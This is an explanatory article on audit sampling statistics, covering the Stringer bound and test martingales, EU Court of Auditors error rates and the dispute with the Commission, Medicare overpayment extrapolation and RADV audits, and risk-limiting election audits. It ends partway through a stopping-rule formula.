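The bound is easy to prove valid when every payment is either entirely right or entirely wrong, because every taint is then 0% or 100% and the bound reduces to the ordinary limit for counting errors, which is known to be valid. The proof is harder when payments can be partly wrong. Peter Bickel examined the bound's behaviour in large samples in 1992. In 1996 Gyula Pap and Martien van Zuijlen showed that, as samples grow without limit, the bound is at least as reliable as stated for confidence levels of 50% and above, but not for lower ones.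 The exception can matter in practice, since some of the audit firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed used confidence levels as low as 30%. There still seems to be no general proof for samples of ordinary size.

In practice the bound tends to be too high, mainly because of its first term. The €300,000 in the example is the right limit if any payment the auditor missed could be wholly false. If the auditor knew that no payment in the account was overstated by more than 25%, a clean sample would give a limit of only €75,000, and the sample with one error in payment B would give about €119,000. The auditor could then easily accept the account. But auditors seldom know this, and finding one 25% error doesn't establish it.

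We can calculate this added caution for simple accounts. Suppose that 10% of the euros lie in payments overstated by 30%, so that the true error is exactly the tolerable €300,000. The auditor could wrongly accept the accounts only if the sample contained no errors. The chance of that is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000, compared with the one-in-twenty risk the auditor asked for.

This caution can lead to extra work on accounts that should pass. If 2% of the euros lie in payments overstated by 25%, the true error is €50,000, a sixth of what the auditor would tolerate. Yet a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of these payments, and one is enough to push the limit over €300,000, so the auditor would usually have to do more work.

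### Bounds that come with a proof

Part of this problem has a surprisingly simple solution. For a clean sample, the limit is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. To allow for partial errors, the auditor can multiply the right-hand side by the sound fraction of each checked payment. In the example, 99 payments are fully sound and payment B is 75% sound, so

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05 × 0.75

and p is 3.23%, which gives a limit of about €323,000 instead of €343,750.

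The proof is short if the auditor draws the euros independently instead of at a fixed interval. Suppose the true error rate is p or more. Then the sound fraction of a payment drawn this way averages at most 1 − p, and the product of n such fractions averages at most (1 − p)^n. A nonnegative quantity reaches twenty times its average at most 5% of the time. So if the product is at least twenty times (1 − p)^n, either the true error rate is below p or the auditor has drawn a sample of a kind that occurs at most 5% of the time.

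Hendriks (2018), in *Test Martingales for bounded random variables*, developed a family of tests on this principle with audit sampling in mind. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and, after each payment with taint T, multiplies it by

1 − c + c × (1 − T) / (1 − p)

where p is the tolerable error rate and c is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor fixes beforehand. When the score reaches 20, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p. As c approaches 1, the test becomes the simple product above.

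With c close to 1, 99 clean payments are enough to accept at a tolerable rate of 3%, but one wholly false payment multiplies the score by nearly zero, and no realistic number of later clean payments can restore it. With c at 0.5, such a payment only halves the score, but the auditor needs 196 clean payments to accept even a perfect account. Stringer's bound gives a limit of 4.75% when one of 100 selections is wholly false, against about 7.1% for a test with c at 0.5, so the newer tests don't beat the old bound on every sample. But they have a proof that covers samples of any size, and they let the auditor stop as soon as the score is high enough, which election auditors also want to do.

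Auditors can also use arithmetic to set outer limits on the total error, because unchecked money can at worst be entirely wrong. If the auditor has checked €9.8 million of a €10 million account and found €10,000 of error, the total error is certain to be between €10,000 and €210,000. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) combines these limits with the statistical ones. The arithmetic limits help most when a few payments hold nearly all of the money.

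A more familiar alternative is to average the taints and put a margin of about two standard errors on either side. This works reasonably well when the sample contains many errors, and it gives a much tighter limit. If ten payments in a hundred each have a taint of 30%, the Stringer limit is 7.2% and the product limit 6.4%, while this method gives about 4.8%. It can fail badly when there are few errors. In a clean sample all the taints are zero, so the margin is also zero, and the auditor would conclude that the account contains no error.

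### Understated and missing payments

Monetary unit sampling is good at finding overstated amounts because an overstatement makes a payment more likely to be selected, but an understatement makes it less likely. Suppose a clerk records a bill of €101,000 as €1,000. With an interval of €100,000, the auditor has a 1% chance of selecting it, although the correct amount would have been certain to be selected. The Stringer calculation also doesn't apply, because it assumes that no taint exceeds 100% and this error is a hundred times the recorded amount.

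The auditor cannot select a bill that the clerk never recorded. To find unrecorded debts, the auditor needs a completeness test, which might start from the payments a company made after the end of the year.

This weakness does little harm for EU spending, because recipients have a reason to claim too much, not too little. It matters more for revenue. The Brussels Times' *European Commission and EU auditors talk past each other about annual audit* points out that the Court says every year that its opinion on revenue does not cover unreported revenue. The Court's clean opinion is therefore compatible with the billions in taxes that member states lose to evasion.

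### What the Court found for 2023 to 2025

In its report on 2025, published on 8 October 2026, the Court put the error rate in EU spending at 3.8%, or about €5 billion of the €130.8 billion audit population. An error here means money that recipients or authorities used in breach of EU or national rules, which is not necessarily fraud. The Court passed 17 cases of suspected fraud to the EU authorities, according to *CCE*, an account of the report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

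The Court compares its estimate with a threshold of 2%, above which it considers the error material. This plays the role of the tolerable error. For the seventh year in a row it gave an adverse opinion on spending, meaning that it found errors both significant and widespread. The figures for all spending and for cohesion, the money that supports jobs and development in poorer regions, were:

| Financial year | Error rate, all spending | Error rate, cohesion | Opinion on spending |
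|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.6% | 9.3% | adverse |
| 2024 | 3.6% | 5.7% | adverse |
| 2025 | 3.8% | 6.6% | adverse |

The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure* reported that the Court's interval for 2024 ran from 2.6% to 4.6%. The whole interval lies above 2%, so the adverse opinion did not depend on an unlucky sample. With a larger sample and far more errors in it, the Court could show that the error was too large, whereas the auditor in the constructed example could not show that the error was small enough.

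If that is a 95% interval, the standard error of the estimate is about half a percentage point. The number of selections needed for that precision depends on the taints. If every faulty payment were entirely wrong, the Court would need about 1,330 selections. If faulty payments were twice as common but on average half wrong, it would need about 640. Both numbers are a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of payments in the budget.

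The interval also helps in judging changes from year to year. If the other years' estimates are about as precise, a difference between two years has to exceed roughly 1.4 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall from 5.6% to 3.6% is larger than that. The rise from 3.6% to 3.8%, which made headlines in October 2026, is far smaller, and the true rate could well have fallen. The rise in cohesion from 5.7% to 6.6% could easily be chance too, since the Court's interval for cohesion in 2024 ran from 3.3% to 8.1%.

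According to Eunews' *MFF 2028–2034* (2026), ineligible projects or costs made up 51% of the estimated error in 2025, breaches of public procurement rules 26%, and payments without supporting documents 19%. Many such errors can affect an entire payment. A project that never qualified for support has a taint of 100%, even if the builder finished it on time and charged a fair price.

### The Commission's lower estimates

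The European Commission, which manages the budget, makes its own estimates of error. For 2025, it estimated the error in cohesion and related spending at 2.3% at the time of payment and 0.8% once all later corrections are complete. The Court's estimate for cohesion was 6.6%.

Chance cannot explain the gap. The European Commission notes that its figure has fallen outside the Court's interval for the third year running, and gives two reasons. The Commission says some breaches the Court counts are not irregularities under the law governing these funds, so it would have no legal grounds to reclaim the money. The two institutions also put different amounts on some errors.

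Procurement illustrates the second point. Suppose a city awards a €5 million contract for a tram stop without advertising it properly. One auditor might treat all €5 million as irregular because the city should not have signed the contract. Another might count only a quarter of it, reasoning that a proper tender would still have led to a tram stop at some price. The taint is either 100% or 25%, and an auditor can't tell from the invoices which is right.

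The breakdown of the Court's estimate gives some idea of how much such choices could matter. Procurement errors account for about one percentage point of the 3.8%. If the Court counted each of them at a quarter of its value, the total would fall to about 3.1%, and if it dropped them, to 2.8%, both still above the threshold. Eligibility errors matter more. The rate would be just under 2% without them, though hardly anyone would defend leaving them all out.

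The institutions also measure error at different times. The Commission argues that a budget is well protected if the error remaining at the end of a programme is below 2%, because it and the member states keep checking and reclaiming money for years. Their preventive and corrective measures came to €9.0 billion in 2025. This is more than the roughly €5 billion of error implied by the Court's rate for the year, but the two amounts are not comparable. About €6.5 billion of the corrections concerned cohesion programmes from the 2014–2020 budget, many of which were closing their accounts, so these corrections mainly dealt with past errors rather than errors in payments made in 2025.

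The Commission's 2.3% also depends on an assumed error rate for programmes from the 2021–2027 budget, which made up 80.5% of cohesion spending in 2025, up from 15.3% the year before. Few audit results were available for these programmes, and the Commission had been able to confirm the accounts of only 105 of the 380. It therefore assumed an error rate of 2%, and raised it for individual programmes where it had reason to. The Commission calls this prudent, and says it is the main reason its estimate fell from 2.9% to 2.3%, so the fall is little evidence that the spending improved.

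The Commission made the same assumption for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, in 2024, using a flat 2% error rate because there were too few payments to audit. Audit results for 2025 gave a rate of 4.38%. The Commission attributes this partly to large errors in three projects, which weighed heavily in a still small sample, so the true rate may be lower. Even so, 2% does not look cautious compared with that result or the Court's 6.6% for cohesion.

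The Court regards the Commission's estimates as minimum figures, and its auditors called the cohesion estimate for 2025 probably too low, according to Antena 3. The Commission answers that its figures and the Court's aren't directly comparable because the institutions have different mandates. Tony Murphy, the Court's president, also told the Parliament in October 2025 that the two institutions were not looking at the same thing, but he accused the Commission of "overcooking" the disagreement, The Brussels Times reported. The institutions were then in talks about bringing their calculations closer together, according to European Interest's *Commission pledges more alignment with auditors on EU budget checks*.

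A manager deciding how much money to reclaim has to use the legal definition of an irregularity and has good reason to count later corrections. The Parliament, however, asks whether the year's spending was lawful, and the Court's random sample is better evidence for that. The Commission's figures for cohesion depend heavily on checks by national authorities, and in December 2024 it agreed an action plan with 22 measures to improve those authorities' ability to detect errors. This suggests that legal definitions do not account for the whole gap.

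### Payments without a cost to check

Comparison is also becoming harder because the Commission no longer publishes an error rate for the whole budget, as it did until 2023. For most farm spending, member states now report results and the condition of their control systems instead of errors found at individual farms, so the Commission sorts the money into low, medium and high risk. It classed 64% of the spending on natural resources and environment in 2025 as low risk. The Court still publishes an error rate for agriculture and the environment. It rose from 2.6% to 3.9%, but the Commission has no figure to compare with it.

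The problem is worse where the EU pays for results. Under the Recovery and Resilience Facility, its main pandemic recovery fund, a government receives money for reaching agreed milestones and targets, whatever the work cost. Suppose a government promises 1,000 charging stations for €100 million and builds 950. An auditor can easily establish the shortfall, but the taint could be 5% because 50 stations are missing, 100% because the government missed the target, or zero if the rules forgive small shortfalls. Sampling more payments doesn't help the auditor decide which figure to use.

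The Commission says that a meaningful error rate cannot be determined for similar payments to Ukraine, Moldova and the Western Balkans. The Court examines the recovery fund separately. For 2025 it gave a qualified opinion on €45.4 billion of spending, meaning that it found problems but not pervasive ones. It also found payment requests whose targets had changed without explanation. If a government lowers a target to match what it has built, the target will agree with the record, much as the false refusals at Bank of America agreed with the loan files.

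The Commission has proposed extending this way of paying to much of the EU budget for 2028–2034. According to The Brussels Times, Murphy said when he presented the report on 2025 that if the EU stops tying its money to costs, it must correct what went wrong in earlier schemes.

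## Medicare payments: from a sample to a repayment demand

American health officials bill Medicare providers for projected errors, whereas the European Court of Auditors projects errors to the whole EU budget without billing anyone for the projected amount. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, pays far more claims than anyone could compare with medical records. When one provider's claims look bad, a government contractor checks a random sample of them, works out the average overpayment and multiplies it by the number of claims. Medicare law calls this extrapolation. A few thousand dollars of errors in a sample can lead to a demand for hundreds of thousands.

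Contractors do this in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors, hospitals and suppliers directly for their services. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a monthly sum for each member, and the sum rises with the illnesses the insurer reports.

### The average overpayment and its margin

In a hypothetical example, a clinic has submitted 20,000 claims and a contractor draws 100 at random. For each claim, a reviewer compares the amount Medicare paid with the amount the medical record supports. The difference is the overpayment, which is zero for a correct claim. The 100 overpayments average $30 and have a standard deviation of $80, which is roughly how far individual overpayments typically are from the average. A sample with 88 correct claims and 12 overpaid by $250 each would have roughly these figures.

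The best estimate of the total is 20,000 × $30, or $600,000. This is the midpoint of the range that the contractor can calculate from the sample. A different 100 claims would have given a different average, and the standard error measures how much such averages vary from sample to sample:

standard error = $80 / √100 = $8

The formula has a square root because high and low claims partly cancel out in an average. To halve the standard error, the contractor has to check four times as many claims.

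A sample average is more than about 1.29 standard errors above the true average only one time in ten. The contractor can therefore subtract that much as a safety margin:

20,000 × ($30 − 1.29 × $8) = $393,600

This is the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval, about $394,000. A contractor who always demanded the lower limit would ask for too much in roughly one audit in ten, compared with about half of audits for one who always demanded the midpoint. A two-sided 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end and runs from about $334,000 to $866,000, so its lower limit is about $59,000 below the one-sided limit.

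The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, tells its contractors to demand the one-sided limit in most situations. CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) explains that this limit is very likely below the true overpayment, so the government can recover money without the precision it might need to defend the midpoint. Contractors may demand the midpoint if the estimate is very precise and they have sound statistical reasons.

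Under this rule, the government can demand less when its sample is small. With the same average and spread, 30 claims would support a demand of $217,000, while 400 claims would support $497,000. Checking 300 more claims would raise the demand by about $104,000, which is probably more than the extra work would cost.

### Dividing the claims into groups

The contractor can also improve the estimate without checking more claims. Suppose the clinic's claims consist of many small ones and a few large ones:

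| Group | Claims | Average overpayment | Standard deviation | Claims sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims | 18,000 | $10 | $25 | 60 |
| Large claims | 2,000 | $210 | $150 | 40 |

Together, these 20,000 claims have the same $30 average and $80 standard deviation as before. A simple random sample of 100 would contain ten large claims on average but could easily contain six or fourteen, and the estimate would vary with that number. Stratification, which means sampling each group separately, removes this source of variation.

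The contractor adds the estimated totals for the two groups, 18,000 × $10 and 2,000 × $210, and again gets $600,000. The standard errors of the two totals are about $58,100 and $47,400. Because the two samples are independent, the contractor combines these errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives $75,000 instead of the earlier $160,000. The lower limit rises to about $503,000, slightly more than a simple sample of 400 would give. Selecting payments in proportion to their amount, as the Court of Auditors does, also concentrates the work on large payments.

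The estimate must weight each group by its share of all claims in the population. Treating the 100 sampled claims as a simple random sample gives an average of $90 a claim and a total of $1.8 million, three times the right figure, because large claims make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of the population.

### When the lower limit is too high

The one-in-ten risk is calculated as if sample averages followed a bell curve exactly. They follow it only approximately, so the actual risk can be higher or lower. If 12% of the clinic's claims were overpaid by $250 each and the rest were correct, the lower limit from a sample of 100 claims would exceed the true total overpayment about 9% of the time.

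The provider can fare worse when nearly all the claims are invalid. Suppose each of a supplier's claims is for $100 and 95% of them are wholly invalid. A sample of 30 has a 21% chance of including no valid claim. If it includes none, the standard deviation is zero, so the lower limit equals the midpoint and the contractor demands all the money back, including the 5% that Medicare paid correctly. The contractor would therefore demand too much about one time in five. A sample of 100 reduces that risk to about 12%.

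This matters in practice because Medicare contractors extrapolate mainly where they already expect many errors. CMS warns them that overpayments probably won't follow a bell curve and has the statistician state what distribution the calculation assumes.

### When Medicare may extrapolate

Medicare had sampling guidelines as early as December 1975, which HCFA's (now CMS's) *Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2001) replaced. Congress restricted extrapolation in 2003, and CMS's *Change in Statistical Sampling Instructions* (2005) implemented the restriction. Before extrapolating, a contractor must establish that the provider has a sustained or high level of payment error, or document that attempts to educate the provider have failed.

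An error rate of 50% or more in an earlier review can justify extrapolation, as can a history of similar errors, an allegation by an employee or an audit by the health department's inspector general. Providers can appeal the findings on individual claims and the contractor's sampling method, but not the decision that their error level is high enough to extrapolate.

A qualified statistician must approve the method, and the contractor must keep enough documentation, including the seed of the random-number generator, for someone else to draw the same sample. The HHS Inspector General's *RAT-STATS* describes the office's free software, which dates from the late 1970s and is used to select random samples and estimate improper payments. The office's auditors still use it as their main statistical tool, and providers can use it too.

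Contractors that investigate fraud need permission from CMS before demanding more than $500,000, or more than a quarter of what the provider received from Medicare in the previous 12 months. In the constructed example, the midpoint exceeds the $500,000 threshold, but the simple lower limit does not. All these rules come from the 2019 text, and some details may have changed in the later revision of the chapter in CMS's *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2024).

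### Providers' objections

Providers often complain that a sample is too small. CMS sets no minimum size and gives the complaint no weight unless the provider explains what is wrong with the method. CMS is mostly right about sampling risk, since a small sample widens the confidence interval and lowers the repayment demand. But this is true only if the contractor bases the demand on the interval's lower limit and the sample is large enough for the calculation to be valid.

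A poor sampling frame is a more serious problem, because the confidence interval doesn't account for it. Suppose 2,000 of the clinic's 20,000 claims had already gone through another review, and the contractor left them out of the frame. The sample supports an estimate for only the other 18,000 claims, with a midpoint of $540,000. Multiplying the average overpayment in the sample by 20,000 instead of 18,000 would add $60,000 for claims that had no chance of selection.

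Reviewers also make mistakes, and extrapolation multiplies them. Each dollar in a sample of 100 represents 200 dollars in the population. If two reviewers disagree about one $250 treatment, the stricter reading adds $50,000 to the midpoint and about $42,000 to the lower limit. Two careful reviewers could therefore reach quite different totals from the same 100 files. CMS has contractors consult doctors and other specialists where necessary, which reduces the disagreement but does not measure it. Having a second reviewer assess some of the same claims blind would at least show how large it is.

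If the provider doesn't supply the record for a claim, the contractor treats the payment as improper. Five missing records for $200 claims would add $200,000 to the midpoint. A more lenient rule would reward providers for losing the worst files, though they may find this one harsh when a file is lost accidentally. Providers normally have 30 days to produce records, and the contractor may allow more time.

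Medicare counts some underpayments, and the complaint that it ignores them is only partly right. Contractors must enter an underpayment as a negative overpayment, so a sampled claim underpaid by $100 lowers the example's midpoint by $20,000. But the sampling frame leaves out claims for which Medicare paid nothing, so a claim it wrongly refused in full can't offset overpayments.

CMS says a provider must show an actual error in the method that affects the repayment amount to overturn an extrapolation. A contractor's failure to follow the manual isn't necessarily enough. This prevents a provider from escaping a sound demand because of a missing form, but the provider must find and measure the error, which usually takes an expert.

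ICD10monitor's *The Evolution of the Medicare Program Integrity Manual*, a trade commentary, notes that extrapolated demands can bankrupt a provider and describes statisticians as "almost uniformly horrified" by contractors' work. Providers' lawyers had brought in these statisticians, so their views are not a neutral sample.

Courts have generally been less receptive. In November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a medical device supplier's challenge to a $2.5 million demand (Ferrarin, 2026, *11th Circ. Backs $2.5M Medicare Audit Repayment Demand*). The supplier had not shown that the auditors' method violated the statute or the supplier's right to due process. Government lawyers also rely on older appeals-court decisions. *Brief for Appellants* (Shumate, Raab and Shaw, 2026) cites four from 1991 to 2020 in its discussion of extrapolation.

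### Insurers that earn more from sicker patients

In Medicare Advantage, an insurer's payment for each member depends on a risk score. The average member of traditional Medicare has a score of 1.0. Shumate and colleagues give the example of an 80-year-old man living at home in 2023. His age and sex contribute 0.556, diabetes without complications 0.105 and rheumatoid arthritis 0.421, for a total of 1.082. CMS would have paid his insurer 108.2% of the base amount. If his medical records did not support the arthritis diagnosis, the correct score would have been 0.661.

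Risk scores discourage insurers from enrolling only healthy people, but also encourage them to report more diagnoses. Many insurers search old medical charts for diagnoses that doctors did not report. The Inspector General found that in 2017 such searches brought insurers $2.7 billion for diagnoses with no link to any treatment of the patient. Some insurers faced lawsuits over searches that added diagnoses but never removed unsupported ones.

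The government's lawyers cite an estimate that unsupported diagnoses cost more than $10 billion a year. Two audits by the Inspector General found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

### The validation audits

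CMS checks diagnoses through Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits. It samples patients from one of an insurer's contracts and asks the insurer for medical records that support their diagnoses. For many years it recovered money only for the patients in the sample, so the amounts were small. In 2010 it proposed extrapolating from the sample to the whole contract, but it did not adopt a rule on extrapolation until 2023.

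For payments made in 2020, CMS samples only patients likely to have generated overpayments. To qualify, a patient must rank in the top quarter of all eligible patients in the programme on at least one of two predictive models, according to *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026) by Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises insurers. For 2018 and 2019 the cut-off was the top tenth. CMS then samples 35, 50, 100 or 200 patients, depending on how many people in the contract qualify.

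This selection is efficient, but it means CMS can extrapolate only to the members who qualified for sampling. Suppose a contract has 40,000 members, 10,000 of whom qualify, and a random sample of 200 of those has an average overpayment of $600. Recovering only the overpayments for the sampled members brings in $120,000. Extrapolating to the 10,000 gives a midpoint of $6 million. Extending the average to all 40,000 would give $24 million, which the sample can't support because the models excluded the other 30,000 as less likely to have overpayments.

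Small samples are a problem here too. If CMS demands the one-sided 90% lower limit, a small sample reduces the amount it recovers. Assuming a standard deviation of $2,000 in this example, that limit is about $4.2 million with 200 patients but only $1.6 million with 35. If CMS demands the midpoint, the insurer bears the risk that an unlucky sample overstates what it owes.

An insurer can submit at most two records for each audited condition, because CMS holds that one valid record is enough to support payment. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down On RADV Audit Changes* (2026), CMS told insurers in a January 2026 memo that it plans to acquire AI tools to help the coders who read the records. CMS also said that certified human coders will make any decision that could lead to an overpayment finding.

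### The dispute over errors in traditional Medicare

The 2023 rule allowed CMS to extrapolate starting with payment year 2018. RISE Health's *Federal judge vacates 2023 RADV final rule* explains that the rule also dropped the fee-for-service adjuster, a deduction that would have let insurers keep part of the money for unsupported diagnoses. Insurers defend the adjuster by pointing out that CMS calculates its rates from costs and diagnoses in traditional Medicare. If those diagnoses also contain errors, the rates may be too low.

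Suppose diabetes adds $1,000 a year to a patient's costs. Doctors in traditional Medicare report 100 patients as diabetic, but ten of them don't have the disease and cost nothing extra. The average extra cost per reported diabetic is then $900, and CMS pays insurers that amount for each one. An insurer with the same error rate reports 100 diabetics, receives $90,000 and spends an extra $90,000 on the 90 who have the disease. If CMS takes back the money for the other ten after an audit, the insurer loses $9,000 even though the original payment matched its costs.

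An insurer with 20 false diagnoses in 100 would also receive $90,000, but its 80 real diabetics would cost $80,000. It would be overpaid by $10,000, yet an audit without an adjuster would reclaim $18,000 (20 × $900). The adjuster is meant to correct for this $8,000 difference.

CMS answers that the audits enforce a duty to document each diagnosis, and that concerns about rates don't justify recovering less. The law does require insurers to return payments for unsupported diagnoses. But in the example, the honest insurer is still underpaid unless CMS also corrects its rates. The practical effect depends on how many diagnoses in traditional Medicare are false and how much they affect the rates. Congress also requires CMS to correct in the other direction, by cutting all Medicare Advantage risk scores by at least 5.9% to allow for insurers' more intensive reporting.

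### The Texas ruling and the position in late 2026

In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every eligible contract for each payment year and speed up the audits for 2018 to 2024. On 25 September a federal judge in Texas struck down the 2023 rule in a case brought by the insurer Humana. Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* (2025) describes the ground as procedural. The judge found that the reasons CMS gave for dropping the adjuster were not a "logical outgrowth" of those in its 2018 proposal, so the public had not had a proper chance to comment. Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 CMS final rule on RADV audits* (2025) notes that the ruling did not address the rule's substance, so it does not support the claim that the sampling was unsound.

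The ruling still had a large practical effect because about 550 contracts were under audit for 2019. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* concluded that CMS would have to finish those audits without extrapolation and with the adjuster. CMS kept auditing and appealed in November 2025. Crowell & Moring reported in March 2026 that CMS had not decided whether to extrapolate the results for 2020.

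On appeal, Shumate and colleagues argue that the proposed and final rules were the same in substance, since both omitted the adjuster, and that an agency may improve its reasons after reading public comments. America's Health Insurance Plans, the insurers' trade association, replies in its *Amicus Brief* (2026) that the public never had a chance to comment on the decision to reject actuarial equivalence as a matter of law. Actuarial equivalence is the requirement that payments to insurers match the expected cost of the same patients in traditional Medicare. When the appeals court heard the case on 5 October 2026, the judges seemed hesitant to accept the government's argument, according to Brewer's *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA* (2026).

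CMS has meanwhile restarted the rulemaking. On 16 November it proposed a rule that would let it extrapolate without an adjuster, starting with payment year 2018. Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) reports that CMS also wants to sample and extrapolate within subgroups of patients, which would allow smaller samples. That could answer the objection about the frame if CMS extends each result only to the subgroup it sampled.

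EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reported that CMS estimates the changes could bring in an average of $9 billion per payment year. Comments on the proposal close on 19 January 2027. As of late November 2026, CMS had begun audits for 2018 to 2021, 2023 and 2024 but had not published any findings. It expected to start issuing findings for 2018 and 2019 by the end of the year.

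## Election audits: sampling until the outcome is confirmed

In a risk-limiting audit, election officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough to keep the risk of confirming the wrong winner within a limit they set beforehand. They only need to establish who won, not the exact number of votes. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot, and that count replaces the reported result. Election officials can extend their sample as often as they need to, whereas mortgage examiners extend theirs at most once and a Medicare contractor usually draws one sample and accepts its margin of error.

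### Why a fixed percentage is the wrong size

The older approach is to recount a fixed share of the ballots. In California, for example, each county counted the votes in 1% of its precincts (Lindeman and Stark, *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, 2012). In 2026 Wyoming had its counties hand count 5% of the ballots in certain races. All 23 counties confirmed the machine results in the general election, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). Campbell County found ten discrepancies and attributed all of them to mistakes by its hand counters.

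A 5% count is too large when the result is clear and too small when it is close. In a race with a million ballots and a 60–40 result, officials would count 50,000 ballots, but they could confirm the winner with about 150 on average. Now suppose a town with 2,000 ballots reports that its mayor won by 40 votes, but a machine fault gave the reported winner 21 of the other candidate's votes. The other candidate actually won, but a random 5% of the ballots has a 34% chance of including none of the 21.

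### The risk limit

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit leaves a wrong outcome uncorrected. An outcome is wrong if a full hand count of the paper ballots would show a different winner. Lindeman and Stark stress that the limit applies whatever caused the wrong outcome, including software bugs and fraud.

A 5% risk limit means that if the reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a 5% chance of failing to correct it. People often mistake this for the chance that the final result is wrong, which also depends on how often reported outcomes are wrong. If one reported outcome in 1,000 is wrong, an audit with a 5% limit leaves at most one election in 20,000 with the wrong winner. The audit can't replace a right outcome with a wrong one, because only a full hand count changes the result.

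*The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) points out that an auditor who always orders a full hand count satisfies any risk limit. The statistical problem is how to satisfy the limit while examining fewer ballots.

### Ballot polling

In a ballot-polling audit, officials sample ballots much as a pollster samples voters. They need to know the reported winner and margin, but no other data from the voting machines.

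Suppose one candidate reportedly beat another by 55% to 45%. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and draws ballots at random, returning each to the pile before drawing the next. The chance of drawing a vote for the reported winner is 0.50 if the result was a tie and 0.55 if the report is right. A vote for the winner therefore multiplies the score by 0.55 / 0.50, or 1.10. A vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90, and a blank ballot leaves it unchanged. For a 5% risk limit, the auditor stops when the score reaches 1 / 0.05, or 20.

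If the sample happens to match the reported result exactly, the score grows like this:

| Ballots drawn | For the winner | For the loser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 1.65 |
| 200 | 110 | 90 | 2.72 |
| 400 | 220 | 180 | 7.4 |
| 600 | 330 | 270 | 20.2 |

Each ballot adds an average of 0.55 × ln(1.10) + 0.45 × ln(0.90), or about 0.0050, to the logarithm of the score. The logarithm has to reach ln(20), or about 3.0, which takes 598 ballots. The last ballot usually carries the score slightly past 20, which raises the average to about 608 ballots.

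The test is called BRAVO, and *PROVIDENCE* (2022) describes it as the most popular ballot-polling audit. It is a version of a sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. With more than two candidates, the auditor keeps a separate score for the winner against each loser and continues sampling until every score reaches the threshold.

The number of ballots needed varies widely by chance. The auditor could stop after 32 ballots if all of them were for the winner. Officials often fetch ballots in large rounds rather than one at a time. For about a 90% chance of finishing in the first round, *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) suggests making that round two to four times the average number needed, or roughly 1,200 to 2,400 ballots here.

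As with other random samples, the number of ballots an audit needs to check hardly depends on how many were cast. Lindeman and Stark calculate that, at a 10% risk limit, officials could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where he had 61.1% of the vote, by checking about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots.

### Why looking after every ballot is safe

In an ordinary significance test, the 5% error rate holds for one look at a sample whose size the auditor fixed in advance. Suppose the race was a tie, and after each ballot the auditor tests whether a tie would produce such a large lead less than 5% of the time. At any one sample size, the risk of wrongly confirming the winner is at most 5%, but the risk of doing so at least once in the first 20 ballots is almost 10%. This risk keeps growing with more ballots, and an auditor who never stops testing is certain to confirm the winner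 eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

The BRAVO score avoids this problem because it does not rise on average when the reported winner didn't win. In a tie, the next vote multiplies the score by 0.5 × 1.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 on average, which is 1. If the reported winner lost, the average multiplier is below 1. The score starts at 1, so in either case its average never exceeds 1, however many ballots the auditor draws.

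Among a large number of audits of wrong outcomes, each of which stops if its score reaches 20, at most 5% can ever reach 20. No score can be negative, so if more than 5% did, those audits alone would bring the average score above 1. The 5% limit holds no matter when the auditor checks the score, so statisticians call the test anytime-valid. Hendriks's tests for financial audits rely on the same property.

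The 5% is a worst case. If the reported loser really won by 55% to 45%, the chance of confirming the wrong winner is below one in 8,000. This follows from applying the same argument to the cube of the score, which shrinks slightly on average with each ballot, since 0.45 × 1.10³ + 0.55 × 0.90³ is 0.9999, and has to reach 8,000 before the auditor stops.

### Ballot comparison

A ballot-comparison audit needs far fewer ballots but more data. Officials first check that the voting system's records of individual ballots add up to the reported totals. They then draw ballots at random and compare each one with the machine's record of it. Fewer ballots are enough because the audit measures only discrepancies between the paper and the record, not differences between voters.

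In an election with 100,000 ballots and a reported result of 55,000 to 45,000, switched votes could have changed the winner only if at least 5,000 ballots, or 5%, were recorded for the wrong candidate. As with the ambulance records, a sample of 59 records with no errors rules out an error rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. Errors that drop or add a vote would have to affect twice as many ballots to change the winner, so they are easier to find.

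Real audits have to allow for small discrepancies, such as a faint mark that the machine missed. Lindeman and Stark give a simple stopping rule for a 10% risk limit. The auditor may stop after n ballots if

n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4 × (o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) / m

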